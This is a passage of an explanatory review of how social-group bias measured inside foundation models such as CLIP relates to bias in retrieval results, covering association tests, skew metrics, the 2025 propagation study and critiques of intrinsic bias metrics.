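# How social-group bias carries from foundation models into retrieval and generation

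## How encoders represent people, and how bias is measured

A foundation model is one that developers train once on a very large amount of data and then reuse for many tasks, such as searching a photo library or captioning its pictures. Social-group bias in such a model is a systematic link between a group of people, such as women or Black men, and some quality, often a good or bad one. Many products use the same few foundation models, so a link in one model could affect many results, from the photos a search returns to the order of names on a recruiter's screen. Researchers disagree about how much these links affect such results in practice.

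They share a vocabulary for it. Intrinsic bias is bias that they measure inside the model, in its representations or in its associations when they probe it directly. Extrinsic bias is bias in the results of a task. Propagation is the carrying of intrinsic bias into task results, and the usual measure of it is a correlation between the two. (Usage varies a little. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, reserve "extrinsic" for bias that enters when developers train a model further for a specific task.)

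### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder is a model, or part of one, that turns an input such as a word, a sentence or a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that input. GloVe, a widely used word encoder, gives each word 300 numbers, derived from counts of the words that occur near it in a huge body of web text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings.

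To compare two embeddings, researchers treat each as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Two arrows have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 24. Each arrow has length 5, so the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the products are −12 and 12, which add to 0, so the cosine is 0.

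Whatever an encoder picks up about a person's social group is spread across many numbers in the embedding, none of which carries a label such as "woman" or "aged 60". This information shows only when embeddings are compared, but it can be quite orderly. According to Delobelle and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2016 that a single direction accounted for most of the gender difference between paired words, and that "computer programmer" and "homemaker" could be placed along the same axis as "man" and "woman".

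### Training CLIP, and using it with no further training

GloVe embeds only words, while CLIP embeds both images and text. Each CLIP model pairs an image encoder with a text encoder that shares its embedding space, so a photograph and a sentence have a cosine similarity just as two words do. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first CLIP models, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. To cover a broad range of subjects, the team searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

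Radford and colleagues first trained a model to produce the exact words of each caption. This was slow because the text people write next to pictures varies so much, so they switched to the easier task of predicting which caption goes with which image. For each batch of N pairs, the two encoders produce N image embeddings and N text embeddings, and the computer calculates the cosine of every image embedding with every text embedding, N × N in all. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the N cosines of the true pairs and lower the rest. They used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared 32,768 correct pairings with more than a billion wrong ones.

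This procedure does not distinguish fair associations from unfair ones. If web captions use a word more often for photographs of one group than of another, training tends to move that group's photographs closer to the word, because doing so makes the matching more accurate.

The trained encoders can classify pictures without further training for the task, which is called "zero-shot" classification. The user writes each category into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the sentences and the photograph, and chooses the category whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. The sentence helps because a single word can be ambiguous. For example, "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues found that their best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard benchmark, this way, without using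 any of its 1.28 million labeled training examples.

Retrieval also compares embeddings, but over a larger store. In text-to-image retrieval, the system embeds a query, ranks every stored image by its cosine similarity to the query, and returns the highest-ranked images. Image-to-text retrieval starts from an image and ranks stored texts. Both return existing items and generate nothing new. If someone searches a collection of faces for "a photo of a smart person", the system will therefore rank one person's face first based only on cosine similarity, whether or not a face can show intelligence.

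### From word tests to image tests

The standard tests of intrinsic bias derive from the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In that test, people sort words as quickly as they can. They are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairs are swapped. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people associate the ideas.

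Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, put cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word w first gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

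$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size d is then the gap between the two groups' average scores, in units of the spread of scores over all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\text{average score in } X \;-\; \text{average score in } Y}{\text{standard deviation of the scores in } X \cup Y}$$

The test assesses significance by randomly reshuffling the target words into new pairs of equal sets and counting how often these produce a larger gap than the original sets. By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

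In GloVe embeddings, flowers lay closer to pleasant words than insects did, with an effect size (d) of 1.50. Names common among European Americans also lay closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans did (d = 1.41). Male names were associated with career words over family words more strongly than female names were (d = 1.81). Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tested, but they warned against comparing these effect sizes with those from human studies, because the embedding test treats words as its subjects and measures variation across words rather than people.

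The two-group d is also purely relative. Suppose two photographs from group X have scores s of 0.05 and 0.03, and two from group Y have 0.02 and 0.00. The means are 0.04 and 0.01, the sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.021, and d is about 1.4, a very large effect. Yet no photograph in either group is closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones. A model that placed group Y clearly closer to the unpleasant words could produce the same d.

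Later encoders take whole sentences, so May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, adapted the test by putting each word into bland templates such as "This is Katie." The comparison of names gave an effect size (d) of 1.07 on one sentence encoder, InferSent, and 0.05 on BERT, then among the newest. The low score is weak evidence that BERT was less biased, because related tests on BERT gave inconsistent results. A test linking gender to math and the arts should behave much like one linking gender to science and the arts, but the first was highly significant and the second was not significant. May and colleagues concluded that the test can detect bias but cannot show its absence.

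Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, applied the same formulas to images. They tested two image models trained on ImageNet without labels, and 8 of 15 associations matched those found in people. The other seven came from human tests that used only small sets of pictures, so they may have failed for lack of material. CLIP then made it possible to run tests with faces as targets and words as attributes. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 tests on each of 131 CLIP models, and 79 percent of the 3,406 results showed an association in the same direction as in people. For gender, this means that women are associated with *pleasant* more than men are. A test of valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant people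 rate a word or image, can therefore favor a group that is also the subject of many confining stereotypes.

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) tried WEAT on CLIP in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* but abandoned it because the effect size was sensitive to the model, the set of faces and small changes in wording. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

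### One image at a time

The tests so far compare two groups. To relate bias to retrieval, researchers often want a score for a single photograph, and for this they use the single-category embedding association test, or SC-EAT. The formula was already in the 2017 paper under another name. Caliskan and colleagues used it there to score 50 occupation words for closeness to female terms, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in each occupation, so a high score can reflect a fact about the labor market as well as a prejudice. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, apply it to images and sentences:

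$$es(w,A,B) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x \in A \cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

Here w is the one item under test, and the spread underneath is the spread of its own cosines with all the attribute words.

An image might have cosines of 0.30 and 0.28 with two pleasant words, and 0.20 and 0.22 with two unpleasant words. The means are 0.29 and 0.21, so the difference is 0.08. The mean of all four cosines is 0.25, and they differ from it by 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0068. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of words) and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of about 0.048. The effect size is 0.08 / 0.048, or about 1.7, which means the image leans strongly toward the pleasant words.

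An effect size of 1.7 means the image's association is strong relative to how much its cosines vary. If every gap were ten times smaller, making the cosines 0.255, 0.253, 0.245 and 0.247, the effect size would still be 1.7, although all four words would be almost the same distance from the image. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early version of the 2017 paper, gives the maximum effect size as 2.0. With four words and the sample standard deviation, the maximum is about 1.73, so 1.7 is nearly as high as this example could go.

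### Measuring bias in results

Extrinsic measures evaluate a model's output on a task. The simplest is the mean valence, or pleasantness, of the retrieved items. Human raters have scored thousands of words and hundreds of pictures for pleasantness, so a researcher can use a photograph of a face as the query, retrieve the top k texts and average the ratings of the words in them. If a face retrieves four words rated 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, its mean valence is 0.55. The researcher can then check whether faces from one group tend to score lower than faces from another.

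A second measure starts with a description instead of a person, and is a group's share of the items retrieved for that description. If a query returns 100 photographs and 30 show Black women, their share is 30 percent. If the collection has six groups of equal size and the query should favor none of them, each group's expected share is about 17 percent.

MaxSkew@k sums up such shares in one number. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) introduced it for LinkedIn's search for job candidates. Each group's share of the top k results is divided by its fair share, and the natural logarithm is taken. MaxSkew@k is the largest of these values, and it is 0 when every group has exactly its fair share. In the paper's example, 40 percent of the qualified candidates are men and 60 percent are women, and the top 100 results hold 20 men and 80 women.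 The men's value is ln(0.20/0.40), about −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) The women's value is ln(0.80/0.60), about 0.29, so MaxSkew@100 is 0.29.

The score depends on what counts as each group's fair share. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) uses the group's share of all the images in the experiment, while *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) gives every group an equal share. With equal shares, the LinkedIn example would score 0.47 instead of 0.29.

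Berg and colleagues measured MaxSkew@1000 for gender on four of the original CLIP models, using a large set of faces and queries about qualities such as honesty or laziness. The averages ranged from 0.185 to 0.233. If the fair share is one half, 0.233 corresponds to one gender taking about 63 percent of the top 1,000 places. The average doesn't show which gender that is, and it may differ from query to query. The measure also makes sense only for queries that have nothing to do with gender. Berg and colleagues contrast "a good person" with "19th century dockworker", for which a mostly male result is accurate, and they concede that deciding which queries are neutral is a normative judgment.

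The remaining measures compare accuracy between groups. Ramos and colleagues compute recall@5, the rate at which an image's correct caption appears among the top five, separately for each group. They rescale the rates to add up to 1 and measure how far they depart from equal rates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This measure can be small even when the gap is large. With recall of 80 percent for lighter-skinned people and 60 percent for darker-skinned people, it is only about 0.01. In work on text, a common test has a model guess people's occupations from their biographies and compares, for example, how often it correctly identifies female and male surgeons as surgeons. A system could do well on all these tests and still return men's faces for "a smart person", because it can rank accurately for every group when captions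 describe what is in the picture but still favor one group when a query does not.

Once each item has an intrinsic and an extrinsic score, researchers correlate the two, most often with Spearman's ρ. This compares the order of the scores, ignoring their sizes, and runs from −1 for exactly reversed rankings through 0 to 1 for identical ones. If four images rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by SC-EAT and 1, 2, 4, 3 by the mean valence of the texts they retrieve, ρ is 0.8. A ρ near 1 is possible even if every image retrieves mostly pleasant words, and ρ is informative only to the extent that the two scores are measured independently. What ρ measures also depends on what researchers rank. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues rank images or texts within one model to test whether the faces with the worst intrinsic scores also get the worst results. Ramos and colleagues rank whole models to test whether choosing a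 CLIP model with a lower bias score would give a less biased product. The two approaches could give different answers, and both could be correct.

### Portrayal and allocation

Much of the literature divides the harms of skewed results into two kinds, following a distinction that Kate Crawford, then a Microsoft researcher, drew in a 2017 conference keynote reported by Gizmodo. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harm as portraying someone "in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating, or unfair way" on the basis of identity. Allocational harm is the unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. Berg and colleagues illustrate both with image search. A search for "nurse" that shows nearly all women reinforces a stereotype. If the order of the pictures also affects a recruiter's view of who suits which job, someone may lose an interview.

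The same score can thus indicate different harms. A MaxSkew of 0.29 on "a photo of a smart person" concerns how people are portrayed, but in LinkedIn's candidate search, where the formula comes from, it concerns which candidates employers see. Accuracy gaps don't fit neatly into either category. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* puts them in a separate one, "capability fairness", because they are easier to test than real-world outcomes and may lead to harm later.

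Intrinsic tests do not directly measure allocation, such as who gets a job interview. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took names from a well-known field experiment in which researchers sent out nearly 5,000 résumés and employers called back applicants with European American names 50 percent more often. Using cosine similarity, they found that the European American names were also closer to pleasant words in the embeddings. But they had to assume that closeness to pleasant words stands in for an invitation to interview.

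Research on bias in language technology has paid more attention to representational harm than to allocative harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) sorted papers by the harm their techniques addressed and listed four under allocation and dozens under stereotyping, a form of representational harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a broader review of AI ethics measures, counted 198 that signal allocative harm and 104 that signal representational harm, so the shortage of work on allocative harm seems more specific to language research than to AI research as a whole. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) attributes invalid measurements to under-specified definitions of representational harm.

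Researchers disagree about how well intrinsic scores predict extrinsic bias. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues conclude from 114 analyses of zero-shot retrieval that bias in the representation carries through strongly to the retrieval results. Ramos and colleagues, however, trained CLIP-based systems further to caption images and answer questions about them, and found no consistent relation between the bias of the pretrained model and that of the finished system.

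## The view that representational bias carries into zero-shot retrieval

The argument that bias carries over is simplest when a system uses a pretrained model unmodified. A zero-shot system ranks items only by their distances in the model's embedding space, so if one group's faces are closer to unpleasant words than other faces are, those words will tend to rank higher for that group. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) predicts without qualification that any biases in the embeddings will appear wherever people use CLIP zero-shot, including in image retrieval.

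Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues tested the prediction on a large scale in 2025. Several earlier studies had found only a weak or inconsistent link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias, but those studies trained the models further before measuring the results. Ghate and colleagues object that such training can add associations from the task's data to those the model already has. They therefore skipped it and measured the results using the models' original representations.

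Many people use the models this way. Radford and colleagues listed image search among the tasks where zero-shot CLIP showed promise. Wolfe and colleagues report that people downloaded one small CLIP model more than a million times in a month in spring 2022. That model is one of the three in the 2025 study.

An obvious objection is that the link is trivial, since the bias score and the retrieval use the same embedding space. Ghate and colleagues reply that the strength of the link varies considerably between groups, which they take as a sign that it isn't automatic. This only partly answers the objection, because both scores are computed from the same kind of cosines, which by itself produces some correlation.

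### Models and materials

Two of the three models, CLIP-B-32 (about 150 million parameters) and CLIP-L-14 (about 430 million), come from OpenAI. The third, BLIP-2 from Salesforce, links an existing image encoder to an existing large language model through a smaller network.

The six groups are Asian, Black and White men and women. Their faces come from the Chicago Face Database, which has 597 portraits of people who stated their own race and gender. Every face is in the same position in the frame, against a white background, and Ghate and colleagues used only neutral expressions. They left out Latino and Latina faces, citing ambiguity in how people perceive their race.

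Plain portraits have an advantage over everyday photographs, whose backgrounds and objects can distort a bias score. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that slight changes to everyday photographs, such as blurring the background or masking a tenth of the objects, moved the bias scores of CLIP models by up to 43 percent. The drawback of portraits is that people who search a photo library rarely search plain portraits.

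The study also needed pictures and words with known pleasantness. OASIS contains 900 pictures of animals, people, objects and scenes, which 822 people rated for valence (pleasantness). The NRC-VAD lexicon has similar ratings for about 20,000 English words. The study also used 864 phrases that name a group by joining a race word to a gender word, as in "Black woman". Ghate and colleagues put each word or phrase into six bland templates, such as "This is the word happy."

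Each of the eight experiments uses one of these sets as queries and another as the store, and each retrieves the 500 closest items.

| Query | Retrieved items | Extrinsic score | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Words | Mean valence | 0.84 ± 0.04 |
| Word | Pictures | Mean valence | 0.87 ± 0.02 |
| Face | Group phrases | Share naming the right group | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Group phrase | Faces | Share from the right group | 0.76 ± 0.11 |
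| Face | Words | Mean valence | 0.81 ± 0.10 |
| Group phrase | Pictures | Mean valence | 0.78 ± 0.10 |
| Picture | Group phrases | Share for a given group | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| Word | Faces | Share for a given group | 0.78 ± 0.07 |

The first four rows are baselines, where a strong association is desirable. A picture of roses should retrieve pleasant words, and a portrait of an Asian man should retrieve phrases about Asian men. The last four rows test for bias by pairing social groups with pleasant or unpleasant content. A person's race should not cause their portrait to retrieve unpleasant words, and pleasant words should not retrieve mostly White faces.

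### From 1,000 images to a single ρ

The fifth row, where faces retrieve words, is the paper's main test of bias. For Black women it runs as follows.

1. The researchers embed 1,000 face images of Black women.
2. They give each image an SC-EAT score, using the 25 most pleasant and the 25 most unpleasant words in the lexicon as the two attribute sets. This is its intrinsic score, which is higher for images that lean toward the pleasant words.
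3. They use the same image as a query, retrieve the 500 closest of the 20,000 word sentences, and average the human valence ratings of those 500 words. This is its extrinsic score.
4. They rank the 1,000 images by each score and compare the two rankings.

The comparison uses Spearman's ρ. When no scores tie, its formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between an image's two ranks and n is the number of images.

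The average ρ for this experiment across the six groups and three models is 0.81. With 1,000 images, this means an image's two ranks typically differ by about 178 places (root mean square), compared with about 408 if the rankings were unrelated. The intrinsic score is therefore a good but far from exact guide to which images will retrieve unpleasant words.

### How strong the link is

Six of the experiments give one ρ for each of the six groups in each of the three models, which makes 108. The two valence baselines involve no groups, so each adds one ρ per model, for a total of 114. The average ρ is 0.83 ± 0.10.

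That average includes 42 baseline results, in which a high ρ is a sign that the model works. The baseline results barely inflate the average, since the 72 results that test for bias average 0.82 on their own.

Image queries gave higher correlations than text queries in three of the four pairs of experiments. Ghate and colleagues attribute the imperfect correlations to the wording of the templates and to stray signals in the words and images, which they think matter more when text is the query. They also report stronger correlations in the larger CLIP model than in the smaller one.

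The last row of the table comes closest to an ordinary image search, since it uses a word to retrieve faces. The store holds 6,000 faces, 1,000 from each group, so a word with no bias toward any group should return roughly equal shares. The intrinsic score measures how much closer a word is to one group's faces than to a balanced mix of all six. The ρ of 0.78 means that the words that score highest for White men's faces, for example, generally retrieve the most White men.

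The figures for retrieved pictures need more caution. OASIS has only 900 pictures, so a search that returns 500 covers more than half of the collection, and any two searches must share at least 100 pictures. The mean valence of the results therefore can't differ much between queries, and ρ can be high even if a user would barely notice the differences.

### Which groups the models place near unpleasant words

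A strong link between representation and retrieval matters more if the representation treats groups unequally, and the differences here are large in relative terms. Ghate and colleagues averaged each group's valence scores across the face and phrase experiments and standardized them. Black women had the lowest score at −1.43, followed by Black men at −1.31. White men and White women were almost level at 0.44 and 0.45, and Asian women had the highest score at 1.21.

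These numbers are z-scores, not SC-EAT effect sizes. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a value lies from an average. The five published figures fit a standardization across the six groups, which would put Asian men at about 0.64. On such a scale, 0 is the average of the groups, not the point between pleasant and unpleasant. Standardizing also fixes the spread, so six groups with nearly identical raw scores would still produce some values beyond 1 or −1. The z-scores show the order of the groups and their relative spacing, but not how far apart they are in the embedding space.

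The experiments that start from pictures and words give a second set of scores, which measure how strongly these items lean toward each group. White men (0.48) and White women (0.46) scored highest, for both pleasant and unpleasant items. Black women scored −0.58. Ghate and colleagues describe this as overrepresentation, because the results would tend to feature White people whether the query is pleasant or unpleasant.

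A group with a favorable valence score can still be treated unequally on other measures. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (2022), by Wolfe and Caliskan, used faces from the same database and found that CLIP and two similar models associated White people more closely with collective in-group words than they did Asian, Black or Latino people. The effect sizes for the comparison with Asian faces were above 0.4. Yet in the 2025 study, Asian women had the most favorable valence score of the groups reported.

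There is also a gap between these group scores and the correlations, because the main experiment computes each ρ within a single group. Among the 1,000 images of Black women, those with lower intrinsic scores retrieve less pleasant words. These images share the same race and gender labels, so the differences between them must come from something else, such as apparent age, skin tone or lighting. The conclusion that Black women get less pleasant words than White men requires this relation to hold across groups too. It probably does, since the same cosines determine the rankings in every group, but a ρ within one group does not measure it.

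The experiments that retrieve faces or group phrases are better evidence on this point. In these experiments, the intrinsic score and the share of results that goes to a group both compare that group with all the groups. The correlations of 0.91 and 0.78 therefore directly describe how results are distributed among groups.

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan found further evidence of a link between race and valence in CLIP. They used software to morph Black faces into White ones in steps of 5 percent and scored the image at each step. Across 21,000 images of men, closeness to the label "Black" correlated with closeness to unpleasant words at 0.48 (Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks). For women, the correlation was 0.41. Racial appearance, at least as CLIP represents it, is therefore associated with valence, but it accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

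### The explanation by "marking"

The correlations vary between groups, sometimes widely. To explain this, Ghate and colleagues borrow the idea of marking from linguistics. A marked word adds a sign to the plain word, which serves as the default, as "lioness" adds a suffix to "lion". Similarly, a writer who takes whiteness for granted may caption one photograph "a woman" and another "a Black woman".

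Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested CLIP-B-32 on 86,744 photographs from FairFace, a dataset with nearly equal numbers of people from seven racial or ethnic groups. For each photograph, the model ranked the caption "a photo of a person" against captions that named a race. It ranked the plain caption first for 47.9 percent of White people, but for at most 5.0 percent of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino people. When the alternatives named a gender instead, it ranked the plain caption first for 26.7 percent of men and 15.2 percent of women.

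The size of the effect depends on the photographs. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared how well "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person" matched the White faces in three photo sets. The plain caption was the better match for 51 percent of these faces in one set, 54 percent in another, and 33 percent in the third. In two of the sets, it was the better match significantly less often for the other groups.

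The experiment with gradually changing faces gives similar evidence. Similarity to the label "person" correlated much more strongly with similarity to "White" (0.60 to 0.82) than with similarity to "Black", "Asian" or "Latino" (0.11 to 0.40). Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan also looked at the images exactly halfway between two faces. CLIP matched 89.1 percent of the half-Asian, half-White women to "Asian" and 69.7 percent of the half-Black, half-White women to "Black". This resembles hypodescent, the social rule that assigns people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. The pattern was weak or absent for men. CLIP matched 53.8 percent of the half-Black, half-White men to "Black", and the men's Asian–White and Latino–White series showed no such effect.

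There is decent evidence that CLIP treats White as the default, but it is less clear that this explains the correlations. In the baseline where group phrases retrieve faces, BLIP-2 has a ρ of 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. According to Ghate and colleagues, captions mark Black women as different, so models learn a distinct and even exaggerated representation of them, which carries strongly into retrieval. Captions for White women usually just say "woman", so the phrase "White woman" has a weaker representation. As support, they cite Google Ngram counts showing that "Black women" was the more frequent phrase in printed books over the last century.

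Elsewhere, however, Ghate and colleagues conclude that bias propagates *less* robustly for underrepresented groups. They cite the experiment where group phrases retrieve pictures, in which BLIP-2 has a ρ of 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men, against 0.86 for White women. They point out that the phrases for Asian and Black men are much rarer in books than "White men".

The two explanations make opposite predictions for minority groups, since marking should strengthen propagation and underrepresentation should weaken it. Many groups are both marked and underrepresented, so a high ρ can count as evidence of marking and a low one as evidence of underrepresentation, and no result would count against the account as a whole. The ρ of 0.86 for Black women is hard to reconcile with the general claim about underrepresented groups, unless "underrepresented" means only that a phrase is rare in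 books. Even that reading does not easily explain the results for White women, whose ρ is 0.53 when the store holds faces and 0.86 when it holds pictures, with the same phrases and the same model.

A defender could answer that retrieving White women's faces, unlike retrieving pleasant pictures, requires the phrase to convey race clearly. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the result depend on the task as well as the group, and Ghate and colleagues did not test it. Book counts are also weak evidence about the web captions from which these models learned.

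A low ρ in a baseline is ambiguous. If every phrase for White women retrieved almost only White women's faces, the small remaining differences between phrases would be mostly noise, and ρ would be low even though retrieval was excellent. Ghate and colleagues take low correlations as a possible sign that a model represents a group inconsistently. They may be right, but the share of correct faces would test this more directly than ρ.

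### Blended faces and American materials

The Chicago Face Database has too few portraits to supply 1,000 per group, so Ghate and colleagues made more. For instance, it has about 100 portraits of Black men, which form nearly 5,000 possible pairs. They used an image generator to blend each pair in equal parts, then drew 1,000 of the blends at random. They did the same for the other groups, always blending portraits from the same group.

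As a result, the images are not independent. If 1,000 blends draw on 100 people, each person contributes half of about 20 images on average, and an unusual feature of one face turns up in all 20. This makes the estimate of ρ less certain than a sample of 1,000 suggests, since the real variety is closer to that of 100 people. It doesn't necessarily push ρ up or down. Blending also evens out individual features, so the faces are more alike than those in a real photo collection.

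The 114 analyses also overlap because they reuse the same faces, pictures and words, and two of the three models come from one developer and learned from the same data. Their agreement shows that the finding is stable across these materials, but it is weaker evidence about other models or collections of photographs.

The text is also in English, and researchers in the United States created both image sets. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that people elsewhere may perceive faces and pleasantness differently. The group phrases may also treat "American" as meaning White, since the word appears among the White terms in the list of race words, between "light-skinned" and "European". If so, the study counted a phrase such as "American niece" as a reference to a White woman, equating American with White as Wolfe and Caliskan had criticized CLIP for doing.

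Ghate and colleagues concede that their design "does not fully establish causality", but they defend the word "propagation" because the controlled materials leave few other explanations. That is reasonable for zero-shot retrieval, because the embeddings produce the ranking and a skew could not arise anywhere else. It is still unclear whether the quantity SC-EAT measures drives the results or only correlates with something else in the embedding that does.

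### Skew in other languages

In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) examined four multilingual CLIP-type models in ten languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Turkish and Xhosa. M-CLIP, NLLB-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP each keep the image encoder of an English model and replace or adapt its text encoder. SigLIP 2 is a new model trained on captions in 109 languages, with the data filtered to reduce demographic bias.

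The researchers had the models score a short list of captions, such as "a photo of a criminal" or "a photo of an untrustworthy person", for each face in FairFace and a second collection, PATA. This amounts to image-to-text retrieval from a very small store. They measured skew as the gap between two groups' scores divided by the smaller score, which differs from MaxSkew@k. If the score for crime is 0.34 for Black people and 0.17 for White people, the skew is 1.

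Skew appeared in every language. On captions about warmth and trustworthiness, M-CLIP's average skew between racial groups in FairFace ranged from 0.47 in Slovenian to 2.97 in French, and was 2.24 in English. The audit shows that skewed zero-shot results are not limited to English, but it has no separate measure of intrinsic bias to compare with them, so it can't show propagation in the way a correlation does.

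Al Sahili and colleagues go further and say that every multilingual model has a stronger gender skew than its English-only counterpart. Their tables don't support this. On FairFace faces with English captions about crime, M-CLIP has a gender skew of 0.87, against 0.23 for the English CLIP-L-14. But NLLB-CLIP has a skew of only 0.07, compared with 1.19 and 0.45 for the two English models of its size. The paper's significance tests also found no reliable difference between the multilingual and English models, but they could not have found one, because with four pairs or fewer this kind of test cannot produce a p-value below 0.125.

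A second claim, from Al Sahili and colleagues, bears more closely on propagation. They argue that a text encoder shared across all languages carries English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. Results for SigLIP 2 partly support this. On FairFace, its gender skew for crime averages 2.38 across Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, compared with 0.44 in English, although Finnish alone is at 0.21. Results for NLLB-CLIP, which also has a shared encoder, do not support the claim. Its average across the same three languages is 0.32, lower than the 0.51 of M-CLIP, which Al Sahili and colleagues consider largely free of the problem.

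SigLIP 2 has a lower gender skew for crime than M-CLIP in English, but a higher one in all nine other languages. A developer who chose between them using only the English results would therefore pick the more skewed model for the other nine.

SigLIP 2's average racial skew for crime in Xhosa, 42.12 on FairFace, is the most dramatic number in the audit and also the least reliable. Bilingual raters judged only 64 percent of the Xhosa captions to be good translations, and this kind of ratio becomes very large when the smaller score is close to zero. SigLIP 2 gave a crime label to 2 percent of the faces in Xhosa. In Finnish it labeled 85 percent of them this way, but the skew was only 0.21 because the rates were similar for every group.

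## The view that bias scores from pretrained models do not predict bias in use

The opposing view came from research on text models. Its proponents accept that embeddings contain stereotyped associations, but they doubt that scores for those associations predict how a finished system will treat people.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, give the example of a program that filters job applications. If it selects qualified men more often than qualified women, it harms the women who lose interviews. It is unclear whether or how applicants are affected if researchers find only that male names lie closer to "career" and female names closer to "family" in the program's embeddings. Yet of 36 papers on reducing gender bias that Orgad and Belinkov reviewed, about a third reported only intrinsic scores.

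On this view, an association score mainly describes the text a model learned from. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, still recommend WEAT for studying bias in human writing, but they object to its later use as a predictor of harm, which researchers reached "via a somewhat muddy logical journey". A finished system has its own task and training data, and usually further layers that learn which parts of an embedding to use. Those layers, which zero-shot retrieval lacks, may discard or amplify the differences that WEAT detects.

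Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, add that the people a text describes are often not the people who wrote it. They imagine a population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners, where each group uses another group's name as a negative word. A program trained on their writing to detect negative comments will treat "northern" as negative. Erasing that association makes the program less accurate for southerners, who use the word that way, and no more accurate for northerners, who never use it. Correcting an association therefore helps the group it concerns only if its members use the word more than other people do, or use it differently.

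### Pushing word embeddings toward more or less bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier research that had tested whether less biased embeddings lead to less biased applications. They tested this with word2vec and fastText, two widely used methods that produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence.

In each experiment, they measured the embeddings' bias with WEAT, trained a task system on the embeddings and measured the system's bias. Then they altered the embeddings and repeated the process, to see whether the two measures rose and fell together. They altered the embeddings in two ways:

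- **Changing the training text.** To weaken a stereotype, they removed some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper". To strengthen it, they removed some like "He was a talented housekeeper". They never removed more than 5 percent of the data.
- **Changing the finished embeddings.** An algorithm called Attract-Repel moved pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together.

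They avoided the popular method of deleting a "gender direction" from the embeddings because earlier research had found that this leaves each word with the same neighbors. The method might therefore improve the WEAT score without changing how the application behaves.

The first task was coreference resolution, deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the farmer is the one screaming, but a system that relies on stereotypes may choose the nurse. The second task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. A false alarm censors harmless text and a miss leaves abuse online, so the researchers measured gaps between groups in both precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hate speech) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that are flagged).

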